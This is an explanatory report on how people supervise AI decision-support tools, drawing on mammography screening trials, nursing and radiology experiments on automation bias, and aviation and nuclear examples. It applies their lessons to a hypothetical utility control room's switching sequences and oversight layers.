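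People and AI can also miss different things, which is the best reason to pair them. In the Strasbourg experiment, the AI missed eight cancers, seven of them visible as masses. Fifteen cancers were missed by at least one of the five radiologists who read first, including four that showed up only as a subtle difference in density, a type the AI never missed. These numbers are small, and pairing helps only if the checker accepts the AI's correct marks.

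### Ten patients and a red bar

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, tested how people's judgement changes when an AI system's quality varies from case to case. They describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good rater gives high scores to patients who went on to have an emergency and low scores to the others.

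All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. They worked with no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, notes highlighting the relevant data, or both the percentage and the notes. The researchers chose some cases on which the algorithm did well and others on which it did badly.

Participants separated emergencies from other patients 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are changes in the gap between their concern for emergencies and their concern for other patients. For example, if nurses without AI rated their concern at an average of 8 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, the gap would be 4 points. A 60% improvement would widen it to 6.4, a 100% decline would close it, and a 120% decline would reverse it, so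 that nurses worried slightly more about the patients who were not emergencies.

The algorithm did worst on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, so in principle the nurses and the algorithm could have made up for each other's errors. Instead, the misleading percentage led nurses to misjudge those easy cases. Adding the explanatory notes to the percentage made no significant difference, even when the notes conflicted with it. The display showed the prediction as a solid red bar, which "swept everything else away", Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and the researchers do not think participants had stopped trying.

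Nearly all the participants were students, so the experiment provides little evidence about experienced nurses. The task is closer to control-room work than mammography is, since an operator also watches changing readings and decides which ones need attention. But an operator usually has colleagues to ask and can watch what happens next, while the participants judged finished cases.

According to Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025), the researchers recommend that organisations evaluate people and AI together instead of separately, and test across the whole range of AI performance, from strong to weak. A utility could do both by giving its operators twelve simulated outages in which the tool's sequence is right in four, incomplete in four and dangerous in four. It would then report the results for each group separately.

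Averaging the effects of an AI tool's best and worst predictions would hide the danger of the worst ones. If a tool gave its best kind of prediction in 19 cases out of 20, improving people's judgement by 60%, and its worst kind in the other, worsening their judgement by 110%, the average would still show an improvement of just over 50%. Morey and his colleagues add that developers should not rely on patching each fault that testing finds, because testing never finds them all and a patch can introduce new ones. They want evaluations to help people recognise and recover from the failures that remain.

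### Following the machine, and its silence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or lack of output, against other available evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. In the clearest experiment Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

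The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced group, though part of the drop in both groups came from losing useful help. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

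An AI tool's failure to flag a problem may mislead people more than a wrong suggestion does. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from England's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI system that outlined suspicious areas and scored each from 10 to 100. The researchers had chosen 14 cancers that the AI did not flag. The typical reader found 71% of these when reading alone and 39% with the AI. With the AI, the readers' eyes also settled on points in those images slightly less often.

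With the AI, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, compared with 21% when reading alone. The AI's scores may be one reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI drew three outlines, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so after seeing those fairly low scores.

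The study was small and every reader did the unaided round first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the comparison. Still, it shows that c is not fixed for each person, because the same readers caught far fewer cancers when the AI flagged nothing, which suggested that there was nothing to find. The closest equivalent in a control room is software that filters alarms. If it wrongly classes a slow loss of coolant pressure as harmless and hides the alarm, nothing on the screen prompts the operators to question that decision.

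Taib and colleagues suggest that AI vendors should focus on avoiding misses, because readers may be able to dismiss false alarms. The drawback is that more prompts take more time. The typical reading took 25 seconds with no prompts and 34 seconds with four or more.

### When errors are rare

In all of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a tool in daily use should be. It was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases in Dratsch's study and in 28 of 60 in the eye-tracking study. An operator who reviews 30 recommendations a shift from a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 will see an error about once every 33 shifts. On the shifts in between, careful checking finds nothing, and the operator comes to think a quick look is enough. Attention also fades with tiredness, interruptions and a heavy workload.

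Sossavi and colleagues warn that readers may be more vigilant in a test with many cancers than in routine screening, in which case the true c at work is lower than these experiments suggest. But people may also take less care when no patient is at risk, which would make the experimental c too low. Sánchez therefore treats the reader experiments as proof that people are susceptible to automation bias, not as estimates of how often they fail. In the large Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening, readers using AI found more cancers than pairs of readers without it, so any automation bias there did not outweigh the benefit.

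A plant can measure its own c by inserting known errors into the tool's recommendations and recording how often operators notice them. It would block any planted error that operators accept before anyone acts on it. If operators caught 30 of 50 planted errors, c would be 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. Planted errors would probably also keep operators more alert, which helps if the plant continues the practice. If it tests once and stops, the measured c will be too high. The plant should also count how often operators reject correct recommendations, since f can matter more than c.

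### Telling the checker that the first reader was an AI

The Strasbourg researchers also tested whether it helps second readers to know if the first reader was an AI system or a radiologist. They gave second readers this information for a random half of the cases. Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they had it and 13.6% when they did not. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about three times in 100. Both percentages are shares of all cases, not of mistakes, so they can't be compared with the 48% above.

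Second readers were also more critical of the AI than of colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had read first. But final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), and the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists. Some of its mistakes may also have been easier to recognise. Second readers removed 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

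Tougher scrutiny can raise f along with c. Second readers dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI, seven when its identity was disclosed and six when it was not. Disclosure may also have worked only because each second reader had read a page on the AI system's accuracy and typical mistakes before the experiment. Control-room operators normally know when a recommendation comes from software, so a utility would probably help them more by giving them a similar page on the tool's known failures than by disclosing the source.

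### Do explanations help?

Developers often hope that people will catch more of an AI's errors if it explains its answers. The largest recent trial on radiologists gives this some support. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4 in one of three formats.

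| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was clearly larger than chance would produce. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.

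Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps doctors identify and correct its errors. The last column only weakly supports this. Radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw step-by-step reasoning as when they saw almost no explanation. They may have gained mainly by accepting more of the correct diagnoses, and the model was also slightly more accurate in the step-by-step format. An analysis that adjusted for whether the model was right still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But the advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, although this also removed the cases in which the format could matter most.

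The ranked list did worst, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. A wrong answer at the top of a sensible-looking list may have seemed like the result of careful comparison.

Other evidence on whether explanations help is mixed. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports on six breast radiologists who read 200 mammograms. When the AI's output was deliberately wrong and came with no explanation, they showed automation bias in 36% of cases. Showing them which parts of the image had influenced the AI cut that to about 17%. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students, in which misleading explanations made diagnoses worse and correct ones were no better than none.

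The difference may be how easily people can check the explanation. A radiologist can look at the marked part of the image and see whether anything is there, but checking a fluent argument for a diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis. Sánchez offers this as an untested hypothesis, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. This is another reason for the cooperative to display the stored item and the tie switch's current position beside the tool's answer. An operator can confirm the switch position by radio, while a paragraph of reasoning could sound just as convincing if the map were wrong.

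### Confidence scores, training and deciding first

TechTarget reports that Dratsch's team proposed several safeguards, including showing how confident the AI is in each output. The percentage in the Ohio State experiment was a confidence score, and it misled the nurses when it was wrong. Such a score can help only if it is low when the tool is likely to be wrong.

Suppose a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 15 of them are among the 100 outputs with the lowest scores. The checker from the first example, who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 1% of correct outputs, now checks only those 100. The checker misses 6 errors and adds about 1, and another 5 go unchecked among the confident outputs. That leaves about 12 errors, compared with 18 when the same person checked everything. But if the errors were spread evenly, only 2 of the 20 would be among those 100 outputs, and almost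 20 errors would remain. A plant should find out how its tool's errors are distributed before it uses scores to direct attention. Scores also don't help with silent errors, because an alarm that the software has hidden has no score on the screen.

Training alone looks like a weak defence against an AI tool's errors. Sánchez describes a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors who saw language-model suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who saw unaltered suggestions. The course did not prevent this drop in accuracy. It may have reduced it, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

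The most promising idea is to have people reach their own decision before they see the AI's answer. This keeps their judgement independent, which is what makes a second check valuable. A reader who has already searched the whole image cannot cut the search short because the AI flagged nothing. The eye-tracking study suggests that much of this independence could otherwise be lost. However, Sánchez found no study of whether this practice improves diagnosis. People may search less carefully if they know that an AI answer is coming, and they may give up a correct decision when the AI disagrees. Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without the tool, so an organisation that bought the tool to save time will be tempted to drop the rule. Control rooms could begin with decisions that are hard to reverse, and compare the results with those of crews who see the recommendation straight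 away.

### What builds up with repeated use

Most of these experiments lasted a few dozen cases at most, while operators may use the same tool for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of this kind of assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changed as they got used to it. They propose measuring four effects.

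Suppose operators who have never had a tool get 80% of decisions right, and others get 88% right on the day they first receive it. The immediate effect is a gain of 8 points. After a year of use, the second group gets 83% right, while operators who have never had the tool still get 80% right without it and would still get 88% right on their first day with it. The habituation effect is a loss of 5 points, and the global effect, the sum of the two, is a gain of 3. If the experienced users get only 76% right on a day without the tool, the skilling effect is a loss of 4 points. A one-day experiment would have measured only the 8-point gain.

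A longer trial can also be misleading. Many trials randomize, case by case, whether a person sees the AI's output, so everyone uses the tool only part of the time and forms weaker habits than they would in real use. Suppose that using a tool for every decision gradually makes operators 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong, and that using it for half of their decisions makes them only 5 points more likely. A trial that shows them the output half the time would then overestimate by 5 points how often they will catch the tool's errors in real use.

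Wang and Baiocchi show that the same trial would understate the tool's average benefit. If the tool is right 98% of the time and each decision has two options, agreeing with it more often usually leads to the right answer, and the trial would understate accuracy by about 4.8 points. Both distortions occur together because, as people come to trust a good tool, their average accuracy improves but they become less likely to stop its rare bad mistakes. That is a bad trade-off wherever one such mistake can kill someone.

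Alert fatigue, in which people ignore a tool more as they see it make mistakes, has the opposite effect and makes a case-by-case trial overstate the benefit. In their treatment of it, Wang and Baiocchi assume that people quickly find out when the tool was wrong. Control room operators can recognize a false alarm when they investigate and find nothing, but they often don't find out quickly when the tool misses a problem. The same crew could therefore start to ignore the tool's alarms while trusting it more when it raises none.

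To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and others either gain or lose it at staggered dates. In their simulations, with a habit effect of 10 points, this design estimated the average benefit more accurately than a case-by-case trial only with about 830 or more participants. It also assumes that participants do not influence each other, which is unrealistic for a crew on the same shift. The calculations use simple models of behaviour rather than measurements. They cover tools that give one fixed recommendation, so they do not directly describe conversations with a language model.

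No plant has 830 control-room operators, but several utilities could run such a trial together, assigning whole control rooms to each schedule. A single plant could give half its crews the tool six months before the rest. It would test all crews in the simulator with the same planted errors at the start, just before the second group receives the tool, and every six months after that. If the early crews catch fewer errors at the second test than the others do when they first try the tool, that would be a warning that habit is weakening the plant's checks.

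## Ways of arranging supervision

A supervision arrangement sets out who checks whose output, when they check it, and what power they have to change it. A check's value depends partly on when it happens and what the checker can do about a mistake. Most arrangements for AI tools are one of five types or a mixture of them.

### One feeder under five arrangements

Suppose a storm damages feeder 7 at the Midwestern cooperative, and a line crew needs it de-energized before starting repairs. An AI tool drafts the switching sequence. The draft opens the substation breaker but leaves out the check on tie switch 14. Another crew closed that switch by hand an hour ago and has not told the control room, so the feeder will stay live even with the breaker open.

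Under approval, the software takes no action until a person accepts its output. The operator reads the draft and can catch the omission if she knows about the tie switch or opens the stored item about it. But if the last 300 drafts were right, automation bias makes her more likely to only glance at this one. She also has to approve every sequence before it can be carried out, so a backlog builds up on a stormy night.

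Under veto, the software starts the sequence after a countdown of, say, 60 seconds, unless the operator stops it. She would have to notice a missing step in that time while dealing with other feeders. If a phone call distracts her, the software goes ahead without her, whereas under approval it would wait and the repair would be delayed.

Under delegation, the software handles the cases it classes as routine and passes the others to a person, so safety depends on the rule that sorts the cases. The software classes feeder 7 as routine because its records show the tie switch open, so no operator sees the sequence. A rule that sent every feeder with a tie switch to an operator, whatever the switch's recorded position, would have given someone a chance to catch the mistake.

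Under arbitration, the operator writes her own sequence before she sees the tool's, and if the two differ, the shift supervisor decides between them. Here she includes the check on switch 14, which the tool omits, so the supervisor sees the disagreement. The supervisor may still drop the check, because the display shows the switch open. If the operator had also forgotten the check, the two sequences would have matched and the supervisor would not have seen them.

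Under back-checking, the operator writes the sequence, then the tool compares it with the cooperative's records and warns her of anything missing. The tool's omission does no harm here, because the crew works from her sequence. But if she forgets the switch, a tool with the same gap will not warn her.

Under all five, the crew's own voltage test should still reveal the mistake.

The table compares the arrangements using invented figures for a cooperative that needs 1,000 switching sequences a year. Writing a sequence takes 15 minutes, checking one takes 6, and settling a disagreement or an alert takes 10. One case in ten goes to a person under delegation, and one in ten leads to a disagreement or an alert under arbitration and back-checking.

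| Arrangement | Errors caught | Errors missed | Expert hours a year | Time needed before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Those the operator spots on reading | Plausible ones, especially from a tool that is usually right | 100 | Minutes, and cases queue |
| Veto | Those the operator spots before the countdown ends | Anything that happens while she is busy elsewhere | Up to 100, if someone really watches | Seconds |
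| Delegation | Those in cases the software passes on | All those in cases it wrongly classes as routine | 25 | None for routine cases |
| Arbitration | Those that only the person or only the tool makes | Those both make, and correct warnings the arbitrator rejects | 267 | The longest, with a second decision when the first two differ |
| Back-checking | The person's slips, if the tool's records reveal them | Gaps the tool shares, and correct alerts the person dismisses | 267 | As long as unaided work, plus the alerts |

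Whether the tool saves time depends on how the cooperative works now. If one operator writes each sequence and nobody checks it, the work takes 250 hours, and arbitration or back-checking adds to that. If a second operator already checks every sequence, the work takes 350 hours, and replacing the second operator with the tool saves 83 hours. Breast screening in Europe normally uses two human readers for every woman, so the tool can replace one of them. A control room with one operator per desk has no second reader to replace, so it shouldn't expect the savings that screening programmes report.

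Researchers have measured delegation, arbitration and back-checking in breast screening. Veto has no real equivalent there, because software that reads mammograms does not act on the patient.

### Sorting cases by risk

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which took place in southern Sweden and delegated part of the work to an AI system. The system scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the scores. For the riskier cases, they also saw marks on suspicious areas, but only after looking at the images without them. Radiologists decided whom to recall.

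*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover about 106,000 women. The main measure was interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one, and so include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. But the margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial does not show that AI support reduced them. It does show that any increase was within the 20% the researchers had decided beforehand to accept.

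Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that radiologists made 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without, a reduction of 44%. With AI, they also found more cancers at screening (338 against 262) without significantly more false alarms. Screening caught 80.5% of the known cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Finding cancers that would never have harmed anyone also raises this percentage, and the AI group had more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue (68 against 45). About half of those extra cancers were of the highest grade, though, so many of them were probably worth finding.

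The arrangement saved so much because the scores separated high-risk from low-risk women well. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, the 2,875 with a score of 10 had 208 cancers, while the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7 had six, so a second reader would have found very little among the low scores. A cooperative could try the same approach by sending a second operator only to the switching jobs that a tool scores as risky. It would first need enough past mistakes to check whether the scores separate risky jobs from safe ones, and most control rooms have far fewer recorded mistakes than a screening service has cancers.

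The trial also relied on experienced radiologists. Only those with more than two years in breast imaging could read alone, and 15 of the 16 qualified. An organisation that adopts the arrangement because its experts are leaving may not have readers this experienced for much longer. Lång and colleagues warned that people may come to rely on the AI too heavily once researchers have declared it safe.

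*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in Germany that came closer to full delegation. The 119 radiologists chose case by case whether to use an AI viewer, which tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. At least one radiologist used the viewer for 260,739 women, and it tagged the mammograms of 59% of them. Radiologists still read the tagged mammograms, but typically in 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for untagged ones. They recalled 1,905 of the women with tagged mammograms, and 20 of those had cancer.

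The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the software had cleared the tagged women by itself. Radiologists using the AI had found 17.6% more cancers than those without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. With automatic clearing, the increase would have been 16.7%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. In the unadjusted counts, automatic clearing would have spared 1,885 healthy women a recall and missed 20 cancers.

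Some programmes might accept that exchange, because a woman whose cancer the software misses may notice a lump or come back for the next screening round. A later check comes too late for a crew that has touched a live line. Full delegation therefore suits control-room tasks such as drafting a schedule, where a later step can catch a mistake, much better than tasks where the software's action is final.

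### Separate readings and an arbitrator

Two studies of the same version of a Google AI system show how much difference the arbitrators make. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used old records from five UK screening services to calculate what would happen if the AI replaced the second human reader. The first reader and the AI flagged 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two humans had flagged. Before any arbitration, this pairing would have raised cancer detection by 18% to 20%.

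Warren and colleagues then had people arbitrate. Using the records of 45,602 women at two London centres, 22 readers worked in pairs to settle the cases that each centre's rules would send to arbitration. Before arbitration, the human-AI readings had flagged 65% of the cancers and the two-human readings 56%. After arbitration, the figures were 49% and 48%. These percentages look low because the researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including many that nobody could have been expected to see. AI as second reader was therefore no worse than a second human, within the margin the researchers had set, but it lost almost all of its advantage in arbitration.

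The number of readings halved, from 91,204 to 45,602, while arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other, which already arbitrated every recall. Warren and colleagues estimate a 40% saving in reading time, assuming that an arbitration takes as long as five readings. Under that assumption, their totals give a saving of about a third, and Kelly and colleagues got 32% with the same weighting. The tool could not process 8.7% of the women, who would still need two human readers.

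The AI wrongly recalled healthy women on 3,124 occasions, and the arbitrators overruled 2,307 (74%) of these recalls. They also overruled 93 of its recalls of women who did have cancer. Routine screening had found the cancer at the time in 13 of these women, and the other 80 had cancers that were found later.

Those 80 matter most for judging what the AI could add. Going by its reported detection rates, the tool had recalled about 105 women whose cancers surfaced later (27% of 136 and 29% of 235). The arbitrators dismissed roughly three in four of these early warnings, about the same share as of its false alarms, so arbitration hardly distinguished hard-to-see cancers from false alarms.

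The loss is smaller than it sounds, because an early warning helps only if it points to the right place. The researchers could compare the AI's marks with the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked the wrong spot in 36 of them, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer along with harmless areas. The arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, for three-quarters of the 93 women. A spot that has not changed in three years is usually harmless.

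An operator who knows that a certain compressor always sounds bad on a cold start dismisses alarms in the same way. She is usually right, and her knowledge prevents many unnecessary call-outs, but it also makes it easy to dismiss the alarm on a cold start when the compressor really is failing. A plant that adds an arbitrator should therefore record what happened after every warning, whether it was accepted or overruled. Otherwise its staff will not find out how many real alarms the arbitrator removed along with the false ones.

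### Checking work that a person has finished

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen added an AI check after the human decision (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Two people read each of 10,889 women's mammograms and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's results. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI flagged her mammograms, two or three senior readers reviewed them with the AI's marks.

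This happened in 1,345 cases. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer, in addition to the 106 women whose cancers ordinary reading had found. Four of the 11 had already been through human arbitration. The extra check found one cancer for every 122 alerts. Reviewers spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of the alerts and found three of the 11 cancers in these quick reviews.

Back-checking keeps the first human judgement independent, but in Aberdeen it led to 6% more readings and 11% more recalls than the ordinary service. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,290 women whom the reviewers did not recall had cancer, because the three-year follow-up is not complete. In more than half of these cases, the reviewers decided against recall because the earlier mammograms looked the same, a reason also given in the London study.

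The German study included a similar check. When a radiologist marked a mammogram as clear and the software rated it highly suspicious, the viewer displayed an alert and a suggested location. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts shown. This was a much higher yield than in Aberdeen. The German software alerted radiologists much less often, and the Aberdeen alerts concerned only women whom a team of readers had already cleared, so fewer cancers remained to be found.

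In control rooms, the share of alerts that point to real errors probably matters more than the number of errors the tool could find in principle. A team can work through 121 false alerts for each real one when each takes half a minute to check and the images are not urgent, but an operator who faced the same ratio during a storm would soon switch the tool off.

### The same tool in seventeen workflows

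GEMINI also provides the most direct comparison of arrangements. The researchers stored the AI's opinion on every woman and calculated how the same tool would have performed in other roles. The 17 workflows they assessed, including the live check, differed in what the AI did and in how suspicious a mammogram had to be before the AI recommended a recall. The table compares four of them with ordinary double reading.

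| Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the second reader whenever it agrees with the first | 1 fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both see nothing suspicious | The same | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Checks the finished human decision (live) | 11 more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Replaces the second reader when neither sees anything suspicious, and checks finished decisions | 11 more | 0.8% fewer | 31% fewer |

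A hospital that bought this tool could therefore find more or fewer cancers depending on a decision unrelated to the software's quality. The combination in the last row looks best, but its 31% saving assumes that one person reviews each alert. With three reviewers, the saving falls to 19%.

Only the third row describes something that happened. The other rows rest on the assumption that readers would have made the same decisions if they had known that the AI was the second reader. The effects of habit make this doubtful. Without the reassurance of a human colleague, the first reader might also have become more careful or recalled more women.

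An average across studies can be meaningless because arrangements differ so much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI, where the AI arrangement found 29% more cancers, with a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists (4% more) and a Korean study in which it supported a single radiologist (14% more). The pooled result is a 13% gain, with a margin of error from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more. The review recommends against using this result because the studies addressed different questions. Buyers in other industries should be just as cautious about a supplier's single figure for "accuracy with human oversight".

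### Work that cannot wait

In the London services that Kelly and colleagues observed, a woman's mammograms typically waited two days for their first human reading. Sending some of them on to a pair of arbitrators takes staff time but puts nobody at risk. The mammography results probably apply best to other work that can wait, such as inspection. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2026) has worked with industry on how to assure two AI applications that look for problems in images or video from nuclear sites. An inspector who disagrees with the software can usually ask a colleague to look at the same image the next day.

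In grid operations, the time available often limits which arrangement is possible. If an engineer must decide by 14:10 how to relieve an overloaded line, an alarm at 13:30 leaves time for arbitration, and one at 14:00 leaves time for approval. At 14:09, the choice is between veto and doing nothing. A control room therefore needs several arrangements and a rule, agreed in advance, for which one to use depending on the time left. Without such a rule, staff under pressure will slide from arbitration to approval to veto without anyone having decided that they should.

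Large airliners have two pilots, who check each other's decisions. Airlines have considered using only one for part of a flight, and manufacturers have proposed that one pilot could sleep for two hours or more during cruise while the other flies with the autopilot on. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) studied the idea for European regulators in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, using interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

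They found that the lone pilot would have nobody to cross-check a decision in situations ranging from an unexpected change of airspeed to a sudden closure of airspace. In one simulated flight, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin made a mistake in choosing a diversion airport, which the crew corrected after the resting pilot returned to the cockpit. This is a single case, but arbitration and back-checking are meant to catch this kind of error. The plan also assumes that the aircraft would steer itself away from a possible collision, so the pilot would only monitor the autopilot and could at most veto its actions.

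The sleeping colleague is still on board, but earlier research suggests that a person may need up to 35 minutes to become fully alert after waking. The project's own experiment found no such effect on performance, though it had few participants. Taking control in an emergency is difficult even for someone who is already awake. Pilots who ended the single-pilot period early, when they saw trouble developing, had a lower workload than those who waited. This supports calling for help before it seems necessary in any arrangement where one person can call on another.

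EASA concluded that safety equal to that of two pilots "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, and listed cross-checks among its main concerns. It did not find that reducing the crew is dangerous, and manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems. EASA now wants new cockpit technology shown to work in ordinary two-pilot flights before it considers removing a pilot. A plant could likewise run an AI tool alongside its existing human checks and count what each catches before deciding whether to remove a check.

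When there is no time to consult a second person, a different kind of machine can provide the second opinion. In an exercise run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, regulators, plant operators and developers spent two workshops examining a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live reactor data. Their main conclusion, given in OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, was that explanations of the AI's output are essential, but that for uses with serious safety consequences plants must also keep several independent protections, known as defence in depth.

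Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes two ways AI could be supervised. A rule-based program or a physics model would have to corroborate the AI's output, or the AI would serve only as a secondary check on conventional methods. Tight boundaries would also keep the AI from operating outside the conditions covered by its training data. Participants were especially cautious about using AI to justify running a plant closer to its limits.

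Suppose the AI attributes a slow fall in coolant pressure to a faulty sensor. A physics model that calculates pressure from temperature and flow could give a conflicting result within seconds, and the operators would see both. The physics model did not learn from the same data, so it is less likely to miss the same problems as the AI. But if it takes its inputs from the faulty sensor, both can be wrong. The exercise tested no real system and counted no errors, so its findings are the considered opinions of people who know reactors well.

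### Why the operator on shift cannot be the only layer

Each of the five arrangements describes how people handle one case at a time, but some failures can't be seen in a single case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework with at least three layers of oversight, illustrated with a hospital example. Real-time oversight deals with individual cases, as when a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's AI-written report. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together, as when a designer notices that the AI's accuracy is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a compliance officer uses patients' reports to order retraining. At the cooperative, the layers might look like this.

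| Layer | Person | What the person sees | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Operator on shift | One switching sequence | That sequence |
| Systemic | Engineer in charge of the tool | Months of sequences, overrides and near misses | The sorting rule, the records, the tool's settings |
| Compliance | Safety officer outside the control room | Whether staff follow the rules and the law | Whether the cooperative may go on using the tool |

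Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. To monitor a system, a person must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, the person must have the authority and skill to act, and an available action that would work in time. The operator dealing with feeder 7 lacks the right information, because nobody has told her that switch 14 is closed. Even if she guessed that it was and stopped the sequence, she could not change the rule that classed the feeder as routine, so the next shift would face the same risk.

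The London trial of the Google system revealed a problem that could be diagnosed only at the systemic layer. When Kelly and colleagues first ran the system on current patients, without letting it affect their care, it recommended recalling 11% of women at one service and 12% at the other. The first human readers recalled 4% and 5%. The researchers had set the threshold using records from 2016, and it didn't suit mammograms from 2023. After about two weeks they compared the totals and reset the threshold, which brought the AI's rates down to 7% and 10%. A single reader would have noticed many false alarms but could not have known the cause or corrected the threshold. Even with the totals, the researchers found drift hard to detect because the rates varied so much from week to week.

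A tool can also fail silently. In the Aberdeen study, an old fault in the computer system kept the images of 4,992 women, 29% of the total, from reaching the AI. These women all had the ordinary human readings but missed the extra check. At its rate for the other women, the AI would have found perhaps four or five more cancers among them. Readers can't tell a tool that never received a case from one that found nothing wrong. Somebody has to count the cases going in and the answers coming out, and the operator on shift is badly placed to do it.

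Relying on the shift alone also requires people to monitor passively for long periods. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to this, and that productivity targets can reward them for accepting AI output quickly. In the simulator, pilots flying alone reported being bored throughout. Poorly designed oversight can therefore create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. This illusion is dangerous because managers may remove other protections if they believe a person is in control.

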